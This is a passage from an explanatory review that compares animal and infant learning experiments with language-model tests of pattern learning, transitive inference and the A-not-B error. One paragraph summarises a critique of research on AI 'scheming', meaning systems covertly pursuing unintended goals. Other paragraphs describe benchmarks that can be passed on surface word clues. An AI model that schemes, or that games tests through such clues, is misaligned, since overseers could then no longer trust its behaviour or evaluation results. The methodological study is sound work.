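Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, gave European starlings a fairer task that used sounds from starling song, with rattles as the A sounds and warbles as the B sounds. The birds earned food by responding to one pattern and had to hold back after the other. Nine of 11 birds learned this, taking about 30,000 trials on average. The researchers then ran further tests on the first four birds whose performance became stable.

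They measured performance with d′, which compares how often a bird responds to each pattern:

d′ = z(response rate to the rewarded pattern) − z(response rate to the other pattern)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A bird that responds equally often to both patterns has a d′ of 0, and a bird that responds to 70% of one pattern and 30% of the other has a d′ of about 1.05. The starlings averaged 1.08 over the first 100 trials with new strings. They averaged 1.37 on strings of six sounds and 1.27 on strings of eight.

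Gentner and colleagues tested whether the birds were listening for BA, which is absent from AAAA and BBBB but present in ABBA and BAAB. A bird that relied on BA should tell the first two strings from the last two as well as it tells AABB from ABAB, but the average d′ was significantly lower. Similar comparisons seemed to rule out that the birds attended only to the first or last two sounds. The starlings also responded differently to strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs, such as AAABB. Gentner and colleagues concluded that the birds had learned AⁿBⁿ or an equivalent rule, though they granted that some contrived finite-state grammar might also fit.

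van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, objected to the use of averages. Suppose that two of four birds accept strings that start with AA and the other two accept strings that end in BB. All four separate AABB from ABAB perfectly. Only the first two separate AAAA from ABBA, and only the other two separate BBBB from BAAB. The average is therefore lower on both probe comparisons than on the original task, which seems to rule out both strategies even though every bird is using one of them.

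The starlings' average d′ for AAAA against ABBA was 0.99, which is lower than for the real patterns but clearly above zero, so some birds may have relied on the opening sounds. The result for unequal numbers is stronger evidence for Gentner and colleagues, because AAABB starts with AA, ends in BB and does not contain BA. It makes a simple strategy less likely, but it doesn't rule one out without the individual birds' responses.

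### Zebra finches, one bird at a time

Van Heijningen and colleagues trained eight zebra finches on AABB and ABAB strings made from elements of zebra finch song. All eight learned the task and could handle new examples of the same kinds of sound. The researchers then replaced both kinds of sound with different ones, as Marcus and colleagues had replaced the syllables for infants. Seven of the eight birds had to relearn the task from the beginning, so they had apparently learned something tied to particular kinds of sound. Gentner and colleagues never made this change, so their starlings may have had the same limitation.

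Four of the finches then heard probe strings. The table shows how often each bird responded out of 30 presentations, averaged over two rounds. The last column gives the strategy that fits each bird best.

| Bird | Rewarded pattern | AABB | ABAB | AAAA | BBBB | BAAB | ABBA | Feature the bird used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | AABB | 28 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | Starts with AA |
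| 574 | AABB | 24.5 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 9.5 | 1.5 | Ends in BB |
| 583 | ABAB | 0 | 22 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 26 | AA anywhere |
| 602 | ABAB | 3 | 25 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 26.5 | AA anywhere |

These birds all treated AAAA and BBBB very differently, so none of them was listening for BA or counting. Either strategy would have led a bird to treat the two sequences alike.

Birds 570 and 574 had the same training and did almost equally well on it, yet one never responded to BBBB and the other responded 23 times out of 30. On average, the two birds responded 15.25 times to AAAA and 11.5 times to BBBB. Anyone who saw only those averages might think the birds were guessing.

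Bird 570's responses also show why a lower score on probe strings is weak evidence against a strategy. It responded 28 times to AABB but only 17.5 times to AAABBB, which also starts with AA. A bird can apparently respond less to unfamiliar strings even when they fit its rule.

Bird 574 was the only one to cope with entirely new kinds of sound, so its rule must have been more abstract than the others'. A bird using the rule "the last two sounds are of the same kind" could apply it to new sounds, but it would also respond to AAAA, and bird 574 did so only eight times. "Ends in BB" is therefore the best fit among the strategies the researchers considered, but it may not be the whole explanation.

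A later study claimed that songbirds could learn phrase-structure rules after all. *Birdsong neurolinguistics* (Beckers, Bolhuis and colleagues, 2012) argues that this claim was premature because the study's design was flawed.

### Infants and tamarins on the same languages

Jenny Saffran, who had led the 1996 study of syllable streams, later worked with Hauser's group on *Grammatical pattern learning by human infants and cotton-top tamarin monkeys* (2008). They tested infants and tamarins on the same artificial languages to see whether both species learn a language more easily when some words reliably signal others. In the predictive language, "klor" appeared only after "biff", though "biff" could appear without it. Similarly, in English, "the" needs a noun, but many nouns can appear without "the". In the non-predictive language, either word could appear without the other.

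The infants were 12 months old. The table shows which languages each species learned, meaning that it responded differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

| Size of language | Infants | Tamarins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words, 8 training sentences | Predictive only | Predictive only |
| 8 words, 32 training sentences (predictive version only) | Learned | Not learned |
| 16 words, 50 training sentences | Predictive only | Neither |

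The tamarins and infants performed alike on the smallest language and differed only on the larger ones. Some of the test items for the eight-word language were very easy, with sentences from the training set alongside sentences in reverse order. The infants could tell these apart after seven minutes of listening, but the tamarins could not after two hours. The tamarins turned towards the loudspeaker about as often as in the earlier experiments, so they probably had not just lost interest.

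Saffran and colleagues checked whether familiar word pairs could explain why the predictive language was easier to learn. In the five-word version, the pairs in grammatical test sentences had occurred an average of 4.13 times in training, compared with 1.71 times for ungrammatical ones. The non-predictive language had almost the same ratio, 3.23 to 1.35, but infants did not learn it, so pair frequency alone doesn't explain the difference. However, an infant who had learned the common pairs of the predictive language could still have passed its test. Saffran and colleagues acknowledge that the infants may have learned patterns of particular words rather than classes of words. They also warn that comparing two species with one method cannot support broad conclusions about evolution.

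The tamarin results need further caution because the US Office of Research Integrity found in 2012 that Hauser had committed research misconduct, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Former Harvard psychology prof Marc Hauser committed misconduct in four NIH grants* (2012). The office found that early drafts of the 2008 article misdescribed how the monkeys' responses had been scored. Hauser and his collaborators corrected the problems before publication and rescored some of the data. The office also found fabricated data in a 2002 article on whether tamarins can tell AAB from ABB, which Hauser retracted in 2010. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct. The findings do not mention the AABB experiment, but the 2008 article cited the retracted work as evidence that tamarins can generalise simple patterns.

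### Recording what came before the answer

Probe strings test how an animal responds to the material the experimenter meant to present, but the animal may also be responding to unintended cues, as the horse Clever Hans did. The first suspicion was that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was secretly signalling to him. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) reports that Hans still answered correctly for other people when Pfungst sent von Osten away. That control ruled out a trick by the owner but did not remove the real cue, because the new questioners also knew the answers.

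Watching the questioners then revealed the cue. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), questioners stooped very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they straightened up, and he stopped.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. *Can an ape create a sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) reports an analysis of more than 19,000 of Nim's multi-sign utterances, in which certain signs, such as "more", tended to occur in certain positions. The researchers could not explain this by memorised phrases or by a habit of putting particular signs in particular places, so Nim appeared to be following some kind of grammar.

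Terrace and his colleagues changed their minds about Nim after watching videotapes of him with his teacher. Most of his utterances were prompted by what the teacher had just signed, and he interrupted far more often than a child does. Their original analysis had covered thousands of Nim's signs but left out the teacher's. Columbia Magazine reports that Terrace later found the same inadvertent prompting in films of other signing apes, including the chimpanzee Washoe and the gorilla Koko.

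With a language model, the equivalent recording is usually available, because the context contains all the input the model has received since training. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer can search the context for cues that might have prompted it, or remove a suspected cue and rerun the test. The training data may also contain cues, and it is harder to search.

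### Two parallels in language models

A language model can predict sequences with several levels of structure by matching and copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from chunks that contained the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The chunks recurred in random order. Because "c" is followed by "a" in the second example and by "b" in the third, a model that copied what had followed "c" before would often be wrong. In harder sequences, the chunks formed larger recurring groups.

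Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the models.

Some of these induction heads did more than literal copying. Heads in early layers attended to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but some in later layers learned to attend only to those from the right kind of chunk. These later heads depended on other heads that carried forward information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers switched off one of these supporting heads, an induction head in the next layer still found tokens that had followed the current one but almost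 completely lost its preference for the right chunk. The same mechanism may help with ordinary text. In a passage about San Antonio and San Francisco, one of the later heads attended more to "Antonio" when the text returned to the city with the Alamo.

Success on a hierarchical sequence therefore does not prove that a model represents the hierarchy as a linguist would describe it. A model can do well by finding an earlier place with a similar history and copying what came next, much as Akyürek and colleagues' transformers did with pairs of tokens. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit that does this could learn the more abstract relations found in grid puzzles.

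The other parallel concerns tests that a simple strategy can pass. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from surface features of the questions, mainly their words and word pairs. Such a classifier cannot reason about law or causes, so if it succeeds, the questions must contain clues unrelated to the ability being tested.

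The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

On a balanced test with two choices, 80% accuracy gives a κ of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The classifiers had a κ above 0.2 on several benchmarks and did no better than chance on others.

This shows that a model could pass some of those tests using word clues, just as a bird could sort AABB from ABAB by listening for BA, though none of the four finches did. It doesn't show that any model used such clues, so Pacchiardi and colleagues checked whether language models did better on the questions that the classifiers had answered correctly. Some did, but the pattern was inconsistent, and the researchers called their evidence inconclusive.

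### How much caution is right

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming", in which systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, has repeated the mistakes of the ape language projects. They say the field relies on striking anecdotes and attributes beliefs and intentions to models without enough evidence. They ask for control conditions and explicit null hypotheses, which are simpler explanations that a study must rule out. For Nim, one such hypothesis was that he produced signs almost at random until food arrived. His longest famous utterance, 16 signs beginning "Give orange me give eat orange", fits this well. The researchers say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

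Voudouris and colleagues are equally concerned about the opposite mistake, missing an ability because the test is poor, which they illustrate with examples of dogs and badly divided numbers. They propose a comparative science of AI in which researchers check both whether each test suits the system under study and whether a simpler explanation would account for the system's success.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers readily ask whether a model's success is genuine but seldom ask whether its failure is. In one of their examples, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen later gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The two groups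 had not taken the same test in the original comparison, and a strict control for copying would have missed this problem.

They also argue against the assumption that an ability is real only if it works as it does in humans. If a model adds numbers by a method no person uses, they would still say it can add, as long as the method works on any numbers. A table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it fails on new sums.

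This standard is compatible with the demand for null hypotheses, and probe strings help meet both. A learner that only listens for BA accepts AAAB, so it does not recognise AⁿBⁿ, and we can establish this without comparing it to human thinking. The circuit that Saanum and colleagues found can predict structured sequences of arbitrary tokens it has never encountered together, and it still has that ability even though it relies on induction heads.

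## Inferring relations that were never shown

If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, we can infer that Anna is taller than Carl, although neither statement compares Anna with Carl. Psychologists call this transitive inference. To test it, they take a hidden order such as A, B, C, D, E and teach the learner only the neighbouring pairs (A ranks above B, B above C, and so on). They then ask about B and D. A language model's induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it, cannot supply the answer, because B and D were never compared with each other.

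Animals take the test with pictures or smells instead of letters, and earn food or water by choosing the higher item of each pair. Pigeons, crows, rats and monkeys have chosen B over D after this training. Researchers still disagree about how the animals do it.

### End items and reward history

With five items, BD is the only fair test pair. A is always the right choice and E always the wrong one, so an animal that had learned just those two facts would also get AC, AD, AE, BE and CE right. B and D are each the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another. A seven-item list gives six fair pairs: BD, BE, BF, CE, CF and DF.

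Reward history can still favour B. The design balances the rewards for B and D, but an animal's own choices determine which of them it experiences. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* explains how those choices could give B the better record. A is always rewarded, so the animal soon stops choosing B when A is present and rarely finds B unrewarded. C is rewarded only some of the time, so the animal keeps wrongly choosing D over C for longer. Suppose it chooses B and D correctly 90 times each, but chooses B wrongly 10 times and D wrongly 40 times. B has then been rewarded 90% of the time and D only 69%. An animal that picks the item with the better record will choose B without knowing anything about an order.

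The mouse study adds that simple tallies of reward don't explain all the results, although more complex reward models often fit well. The answer may also differ between species, and between individuals of the same species. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports that bees chose according to reward associations. According to Drake University's *relational learning*, a summary of one laboratory's research, damage to the hippocampus impaired only the pigeons that had not been relying on reward values. Averaging over all the pigeons would have hidden this difference, as it did with the songbirds.

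### Setting rewards against the order

Experimenters can test the reward account by rewarding choices of a low-ranking item unusually often. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, first showed learners only F and G, the last two items of a seven-item list, so that F began with a long run of rewards. The monkeys learned the full order anyway, and people were biased towards F only briefly.

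Two years later, the group gave larger rewards for items later in the order throughout the experiment (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2019, *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*). Four macaques received one drop of water for correctly choosing A, two for B, and so on up to six for F, and nothing for wrong choices. When training covers only neighbouring pairs, a monkey that chooses at random gets an average of 1.5 drops from choosing C and 2 from choosing D. If it then follows those averages, it will choose D over C and get nothing.

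The researchers ran the same task on simulated learners that relied only on expected reward. These learners never exceeded 60% accuracy under any settings, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys did better, and were more accurate when the two items in a pair were further apart in the list. Expected reward alone therefore can't explain their choices.

The evidence that the monkeys inferred the untrained pairs is weaker. Later trials let a monkey learn from feedback, so the cleanest measure is its first encounter with each fair pair. With the reversed rewards, accuracy on those first encounters was close to chance, though this estimate rests on very few trials. A statistical model that estimated starting accuracy from later trials suggested it was above chance. With rewards that favoured the higher items, the monkeys were clearly above chance from the start. Jensen and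 colleagues also can't rule out that the monkeys learned ad hoc rules about when to prefer large or small rewards, though they think it unlikely.

A language model receives no rewards while it reads its context, but it can count how often each item is the higher or lower of a pair. If the context states each neighbouring pair once, every item except the first and last appears once as the higher item and once as the lower. Repeating some of the statements would make these counts unequal, and a model could then choose the item that is more often the higher one.

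### Three learners on seven items

Suppose the context lists these six comparisons in scrambled order: A above B, B above C, C above D, D above E, E above F and F above G. The symbolic distance between two items is the number of these comparisons that separate them, so it is 1 for C and D and 4 for B and F.

A copier searches for a comparison that contains both items and guesses if there is none. A slightly better copier also uses the fact that A never appears as the lower item and G never appears as the higher one.

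A learner with stored ranks has given each item a position on a line and compares the two positions. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, contrast such a system with a lookup table. The table can hold any set of pairs but gives no answer for a new one, while ranks are transitive by construction. If the comparison is noisy, distant items are easier to tell apart:

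P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

Here d is the distance, σ is the amount of noise and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The table below uses σ = 3.

A step-by-step reasoner goes from B to C and from C to D, one comparison at a time. Neighbouring pairs need no steps, because the context states the answer. For the other pairs, suppose the reasoner needs d steps, has time for between one and five with equal probability, and guesses if it runs out:

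P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(it has time for d steps)

For B and F, the reasoner has time for four steps in two out of five cases, so its expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The noise and time limits come from *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The reasoner in that paper sometimes starts in the wrong direction, but this simplified one never does. The table gives the expected accuracy in per cent.

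| Pair | Distance | Copier | Copier that notices end items | Stored ranks | Step-by-step reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D (neighbours) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| B and D | 2 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| B and F | 4 | 50 | 50 | 91 | 70 |
| A and C (one end item) | 2 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| A and G (both end items) | 6 | 50 | 100 | 98 | 50 |

The pair B and D separates both copiers from the learners that infer. Comparing it with B and F separates the two kinds of inference, because accuracy rises from the first pair to the second if the learner stores ranks and falls if it reasons step by step. Psychologists call the rise the symbolic distance effect, and have found it in people and many animals. The pair A and G is a poor test because the copier that notices end items always gets it right, while the step-by-step reasoner has to guess.

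Exceptions could provide a further test. Adding the statement that E ranks above C to the context would make C, D and E form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, which no set of ranks could represent. Cheng and Lippl calculated that a simple learning system can memorise such an exception and still generalise elsewhere, but only with suitable internal representations. Language models that they trained further on ordered relations generalised transitively and made the kinds of systematic mistakes that the theory predicts.

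### Transformers that learn to match and copy

The same small transformer can learn to store ranks or to copy answers from its context, depending on its training. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two attention layers to order seven images of handwritten characters. In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training and the context contained only irrelevant pairs, so a network had to store the order in its weights. In the other, every sequence had a new order, and the context listed all the neighbouring pairs with their correct answers. In both versions, the training questions covered only neighbouring pairs.

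The network that stored the order generalised to all the other pairs and showed the symbolic distance effect. Its internal activity arranged the pairs by how far apart the two items were and which came first. The network that read the pairs from context judged neighbouring pairs correctly but was at chance on the six fair pairs. It did better on pairs with an end item, such as A and C, just as the second copier in the table would. Nine of the 15 non-neighbouring pairs include an end item, so a network that got those right and guessed on the rest would score 80%, which could easily be mistaken for inference.

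Geerts and colleagues found an induction circuit in the second network. When they switched off the eight heads in the second layer one at a time, only removing head 4 lowered accuracy much. Surprisingly, head 4 paid little attention to the matching pair in the context. When they kept only head 4 and one of the other seven, accuracy depended on how strongly that other head attended to the matching pair. The matching heads had apparently been compensating for one another, while head 4 passed on information that they all needed.

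Adding the ordinary processing layers that the small network lacked didn't produce transitive inference, but two changes to the training did. The simpler change was to add questions about non-neighbouring pairs. The network then learned to answer them for new orders, though without the symbolic distance effect.

The other change was to train the network on linear regression first. Each context gave examples of inputs and outputs linked by a different hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. Without any training on orderings, this network then inferred the untrained pairs from context and did better at greater distances. It had no induction circuit, and its internal activity arranged the pairs by distance, much as in the network that stored the order. This is probably because learning linear rules leads a network to represent each item as a number, and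 the order of numbers is always transitive. Ten runs with different random seeds showed the same contrast between networks with and without this earlier training.

Geerts and colleagues point out that the original training did not determine whether the relation was transitive. If A beat B at tennis and B beat C, A could still lose to C. A network that guesses when comparing B and D therefore shows which solution it tends to learn, not what it can learn.

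They also tested large language models, including versions of Gemini and GPT-5, and asked them to answer only yes or no. All but the smallest model gave more correct answers when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The advantage was largest when the order did not match real-world knowledge. This fits the idea that ranks help with inference from context. But the words "number line" also imply that the items form a single order, which might help a model whatever method it uses.

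### Opposite distance effects in people and models

Most people know that windmills are larger than toasters without working it out. But if they are told that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to reason step by step to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin and colleagues call the use of stored ranks geometric and step-by-step reasoning algebraic, and argue that people and neural networks use both.

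They expect the choice to depend on how much work each method takes. Ranks take work to build but make every later question easier to answer, so they suit orders that come up repeatedly. To answer a question about nine new items by ranking them, a learner has to read all eight comparisons and then compare two ranks, which makes nine operations. Following the comparisons from one item to the other takes 3.5 steps on average if distances from one to six are equally common. Accuracy should therefore rise with distance for familiar items and fall with distance for new ones.

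Russin and colleagues tested this on 40 adults, who had to work out which objects a group of aliens preferred. During 100 training trials, the participants learned the order of seven pictures from feedback, usually with clues on the screen. They then took one test on the same pictures with the clues hidden and another on new pictures with all the clues shown.

The results matched the prediction. Accuracy rose with distance for the learned pictures and fell for the new ones. With new pictures, people took about 5 seconds to compare neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair. With learned pictures, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, whatever the distance. Only 22 of the 40 people showed both accuracy effects. The response times are more convincing, since 39 of the 40 slowed down with distance when they used the clues.

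The 22 language models were openly available and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. For familiar orders, the researchers asked about countries, US states, cities and animals without giving any comparisons. For new orders, they put ten comparisons in the context, for example between the heights of people with common first names or the populations of invented cities. Each order had 11 items, but the questions covered only the middle seven, because some models did better on items near the ends.

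Four models did no better than chance on the familiar orders, which left 18 for the comparison. When the 18 answered without writing out any reasoning, 15 became more accurate as distance increased on familiar orders, but less accurate as it increased on new ones.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of step-by-step reasoning than it may seem. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy against distance. A model that only copies would score 100% at distance 1 and 50% at distances 2 to 6, so its line would also slope down, by about 7 percentage points per step. Models that answer directly have little room to work through a long chain, and Russin and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of layers may limit how many steps a model can take before it answers. Telling a model that copies from one that reasons but runs out of steps requires leaving out the neighbouring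 pairs and checking whether accuracy keeps falling.

### How much reasoning distant pairs need

Written reasoning provides a better test, because a model that only copies gains nothing from reasoning for longer. Russin and colleagues let each model write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, then cut the text off at different lengths and asked for an answer. For each distance, they recorded the shortest length at which accuracy reached 90% of its maximum. Of the 19 models they could measure this way, 18 needed more reasoning for new orders than for familiar ones, and more as distance increased. Together with the general improvement in accuracy, this is good evidence that the models were chaining comparisons from the context.

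The researchers then found a direction in the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen3-32B, that encoded the rank of familiar items. Erasing it lowered accuracy on familiar orders but not accuracy after reasoning. They also switched off the 32 attention heads, out of 4,096, that attended most to the relevant comparisons while the model reasoned. This lowered accuracy after reasoning but not accuracy on familiar orders, which suggests that the two methods depend largely on separate parts of the model. Each condition had only 90 trials, and the researchers compared the 32 heads with only one randomly chosen set.

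Small transformers that the team trained from scratch showed the same two distance effects. In a separate experiment, the researchers had the networks write out their reasoning in four ways. Three of these led to longer reasoning for distant pairs. In the fourth, the networks wrote down each conclusion as they reached it, such as B above D and then B above E, and needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs. A model could therefore reason step by step without taking longer on distant pairs.

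The mix of orders in training also mattered. Networks that mostly saw a few orders became better at recalling them, while networks that saw many became better at using the context. With a mix in between, a single network did both well. This fits Geerts and colleagues' view that training determines the method. However, Russin and colleagues had given their networks worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, whereas nobody had trained the large language models specifically for this task.

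### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Position* that accuracy rises with distance even when the order is given in context. They gave GPT-4o six comparisons among seven items, which were animals in order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters. The comparisons used either "bigger" or the symbol ">". The model did best on the stated pairs, but they found the usual symbolic distance effect in all six conditions.

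Prior knowledge can't fully explain this, because the model had none about the random strings. The end items may be the reason, since Rane and colleagues asked about every pair, and among seven items, distant pairs are more likely than close ones to include an end item. The table shows what the copier that detects end items would score.

| Distance | Pairs | Pairs with an end item | Expected accuracy of the copier |
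|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The copier shows a clear symbolic distance effect without ranks or reasoning. Russin and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the end items out of their questions. The copier's result doesn't prove that GPT-4o relied on end items. GPT-4o may have built ranks from the context, as the small transformers trained on linear regression seem to have done. Reanalysing its answers with only the six fair pairs would help settle the matter, although few pairs would remain at each distance.

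Rane and colleagues did leave out end items in another experiment, which was closer to the tests for animals. GPT-4o chose between two words and was told after each choice whether it was correct. It soon mastered the neighbouring pairs but performed at chance on new pairs, getting 40% correct. This experiment also removed the comparison words, so the end items were not the only difference. As with the small transformers, nothing in the feedback established that the relation was transitive. The result shows that GPT-4o did not assume an order on its own, but it could still have reasoned correctly if it had been told the order.

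### When the context contradicts what a model knows

Familiar items make inference harder to detect, because a model can ignore the context and still be right. If the context ranks a whale above a dolphin and a dolphin above a goldfish by size, a model can answer that the whale is larger than the goldfish without using either statement. Reversing the ranking makes the answer implied by the context differ from the one the model already knows, as in tests where worked examples contradict a model's prior knowledge.

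GPT-4o's knowledge of animals influenced its results. It was right 97% of the time with animals in their true order, 92% with random strings and 78% with animals in reverse order.

Russin and colleagues ran similar tests with all 22 language models and five kinds of familiar order, for a total of 110 combinations. Although they told the models to use only the comparisons given, accuracy was higher with the true order than with the reversed one in 81 combinations. More reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed order in 98 combinations, and distant pairs generally needed more reasoning. A wrong answer without reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model can't use the context.

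People behave similarly. In a second experiment, 99 adults read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and answered questions based on those statements. For 49 participants the statements were true, and accuracy rose with distance. For the other 50, each question put the animals in a new, shuffled order. This group was less accurate overall, and became less accurate and slower as distance increased. They also made more mistakes when the correct answer contradicted the animals' real weights.

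Longer reasoning has limits too. One group of small transformers saw the same order in every training example and never learned to follow a reversed order given in the context, however many reasoning steps they took. They had practised writing out the steps of an inference, but their training had never required them to reach an unfamiliar conclusion.

A reversed order also makes mistakes hard to interpret. There are only two possible answers, so a model that makes an error in a chain of comparisons may give the same wrong answer as one that relies on its knowledge. A shuffled order helps to separate these causes, because knowledge and context agree on some pairs and disagree on others. A model that relies on knowledge will fail mainly on pairs where they disagree, while one that makes errors in the chain will also fail on pairs where they agree.

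## Setting the pattern against the task

Reversed orders set a model's knowledge against its context. Parts of the context can also conflict, as when a run of earlier answers suggests one answer but the new question requires another. Psychologists have long studied this kind of conflict in babies, who usually follow the earlier pattern. Researchers still disagree about why, which matters for similar tests of language models.

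### Searching where the toy used to be

An experimenter hides a toy at place A while a baby watches, waits a few seconds and lets the baby reach for it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in plain view. Babies of 8 to 12 months often still reach for A. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reports that 13 of 16 nine-month-olds made this A-not-B error on the first B trial of the standard version. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who devised the task, thought the error showed a fragile understanding that hidden objects continue to exist.

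Poor memory is another possible cause, because longer delays lead to more errors. But infants also make the error when the toy lies uncovered at B, so that they have nothing to remember. Diamond, a developmental psychologist, attributed the error to limits in both memory and inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual response. She had noticed that infants often looked at B before reaching for A, as if they knew where the toy was.

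Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and their colleagues instead blamed a motor habit, in which the memory of earlier reaches biases the next one towards A. Such a memory should be tied to the body's position. *Cognition as a dynamic system* (Smith, 2005) reports that infants who sat for the A trials and stood for the B trial searched correctly. So did infants when the experimenters added or removed wrist weights between trials. The paper gives no figures for either result.

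If the habit comes from reaching, infants who have only watched someone else reach should not make the error. Longo and Bertenthal (2006), in *Common Coding of Observation and Execution of Action in 9-Month-Old Infants*, found that 15 of 20 infants erred after reaching for A themselves, and 12 of 20 erred after watching an experimenter reach for it. They suggest that watching activates the infant's own plan for reaching. But 12 of 20 is not reliably above the 10 expected from guessing, so the infants who watched may not have formed a habit.

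In *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2008) proposed that the infant draws an inference about the experimenter. An adult who smiles, makes eye contact and repeatedly hides a toy at A may seem to be teaching the infant that such toys belong there. When the experimenter gave these signals, 81% of infants erred. The figure fell to 48% when the experimenter turned sideways and did not communicate, and to 41% when a curtain hid the experimenter.

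Both lower figures are close to 50%, so the infants may have been confused rather than better at finding the toy. Dunn and Bremner tried a gentler change, in which the experimenter looked towards B. Ten of 16 infants still erred on the first B trial, but they averaged 1.31 errors before searching correctly, compared with 2.75 in the standard version. Dunn and Bremner take this as evidence against random searching, but the evidence is weak because an infant choosing at random between two places would average one error before its first success.

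Results from dogs better answer the objection about guessing. In *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants* (Topál, Gergely and colleagues, 2009), dogs searched the wrong place in 75% of trials when the experimenter communicated with them, but in only 17% when they saw no person, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two hiding places. However, dogs may follow human signals without inferring that anyone is teaching them. For infants, *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"* (Spencer, Dineva and Smith, 2009) reproduced Topál's results with a simulation in which social cues only weakened the memory of locations.

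Dunn and Bremner conclude that the error probably has no single cause. The dispute matters here because the same wrong reach could come from a failure to stop repeating an action or from an inference about what the adult meant.

### A-not-B with multiple-choice questions

A language model makes no arm movements, and the earlier examples remain available in its context, but it could still fail to suppress a pattern or infer something from it. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, turned the infant task into questions with two options. In the A-not-B version, they arranged the options so that the answer was A in every example and B in the final question. They compared this with ordinary examples, using 100 questions for each subject.

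The table gives accuracy with 25 examples. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary examples and the second for examples whose answers are all A.

| Model | Mathematics | Common sense | Winogrande (ambiguous sentences) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 28% → 24% | 92% → 90% | 86% → 78% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama3-8b | 36% → 6% | 92% → 62% | 50% → 28% | 96% → 90% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% → 28% | 94% → 92% | 82% → 82% | 92% → 94% |
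| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% → 92% | 98% → 96% | 98% → 96% | 96% → 94% |

Han and colleagues report a drop of up to 83.3%, a relative figure for a fall from 36% to 6%. At 6%, Llama3-8b was probably choosing A almost every time. But three of the four models scored 50% or less in mathematics even with ordinary examples, no better than guessing, so the mathematics results are weak evidence that the pattern overrode answers the models knew. The smaller Llama's fall from 92% to 62% on common sense is better evidence.

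Qwen1.5-7b improved in mathematics, apparently because it favoured some option letters over others. When the researchers replaced A and B with C and D, its accuracy fell by about a third. Swapping the letters is therefore a necessary control, like counterbalancing left and right hiding places in infant studies.

In a version with five options, the answers to the 80 examples were split equally among A, B, C and D, and the answer to the final question was E. Accuracy fell in both Llama models. A bias against answers absent from the examples could explain this, but repetition of one constant answer can't. With 25 examples whose answers were all A, asking Llama3-8b to explain its reasoning raised its mathematics score from 6% to 18%, still far below the 48% it achieved with explanations and no examples.

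Han and colleagues compare the models with infants and conclude that the models lack inhibitory control. They also report that adults resist the pattern, but they tested only four mathematics students.

These models are now old, and the 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still illustrates the error with the 2024 study. The results may therefore not hold for current models that reason before answering. Some of those models have done well on card-sorting tests, which also require abandoning an earlier pattern.

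### Random and reversed labels

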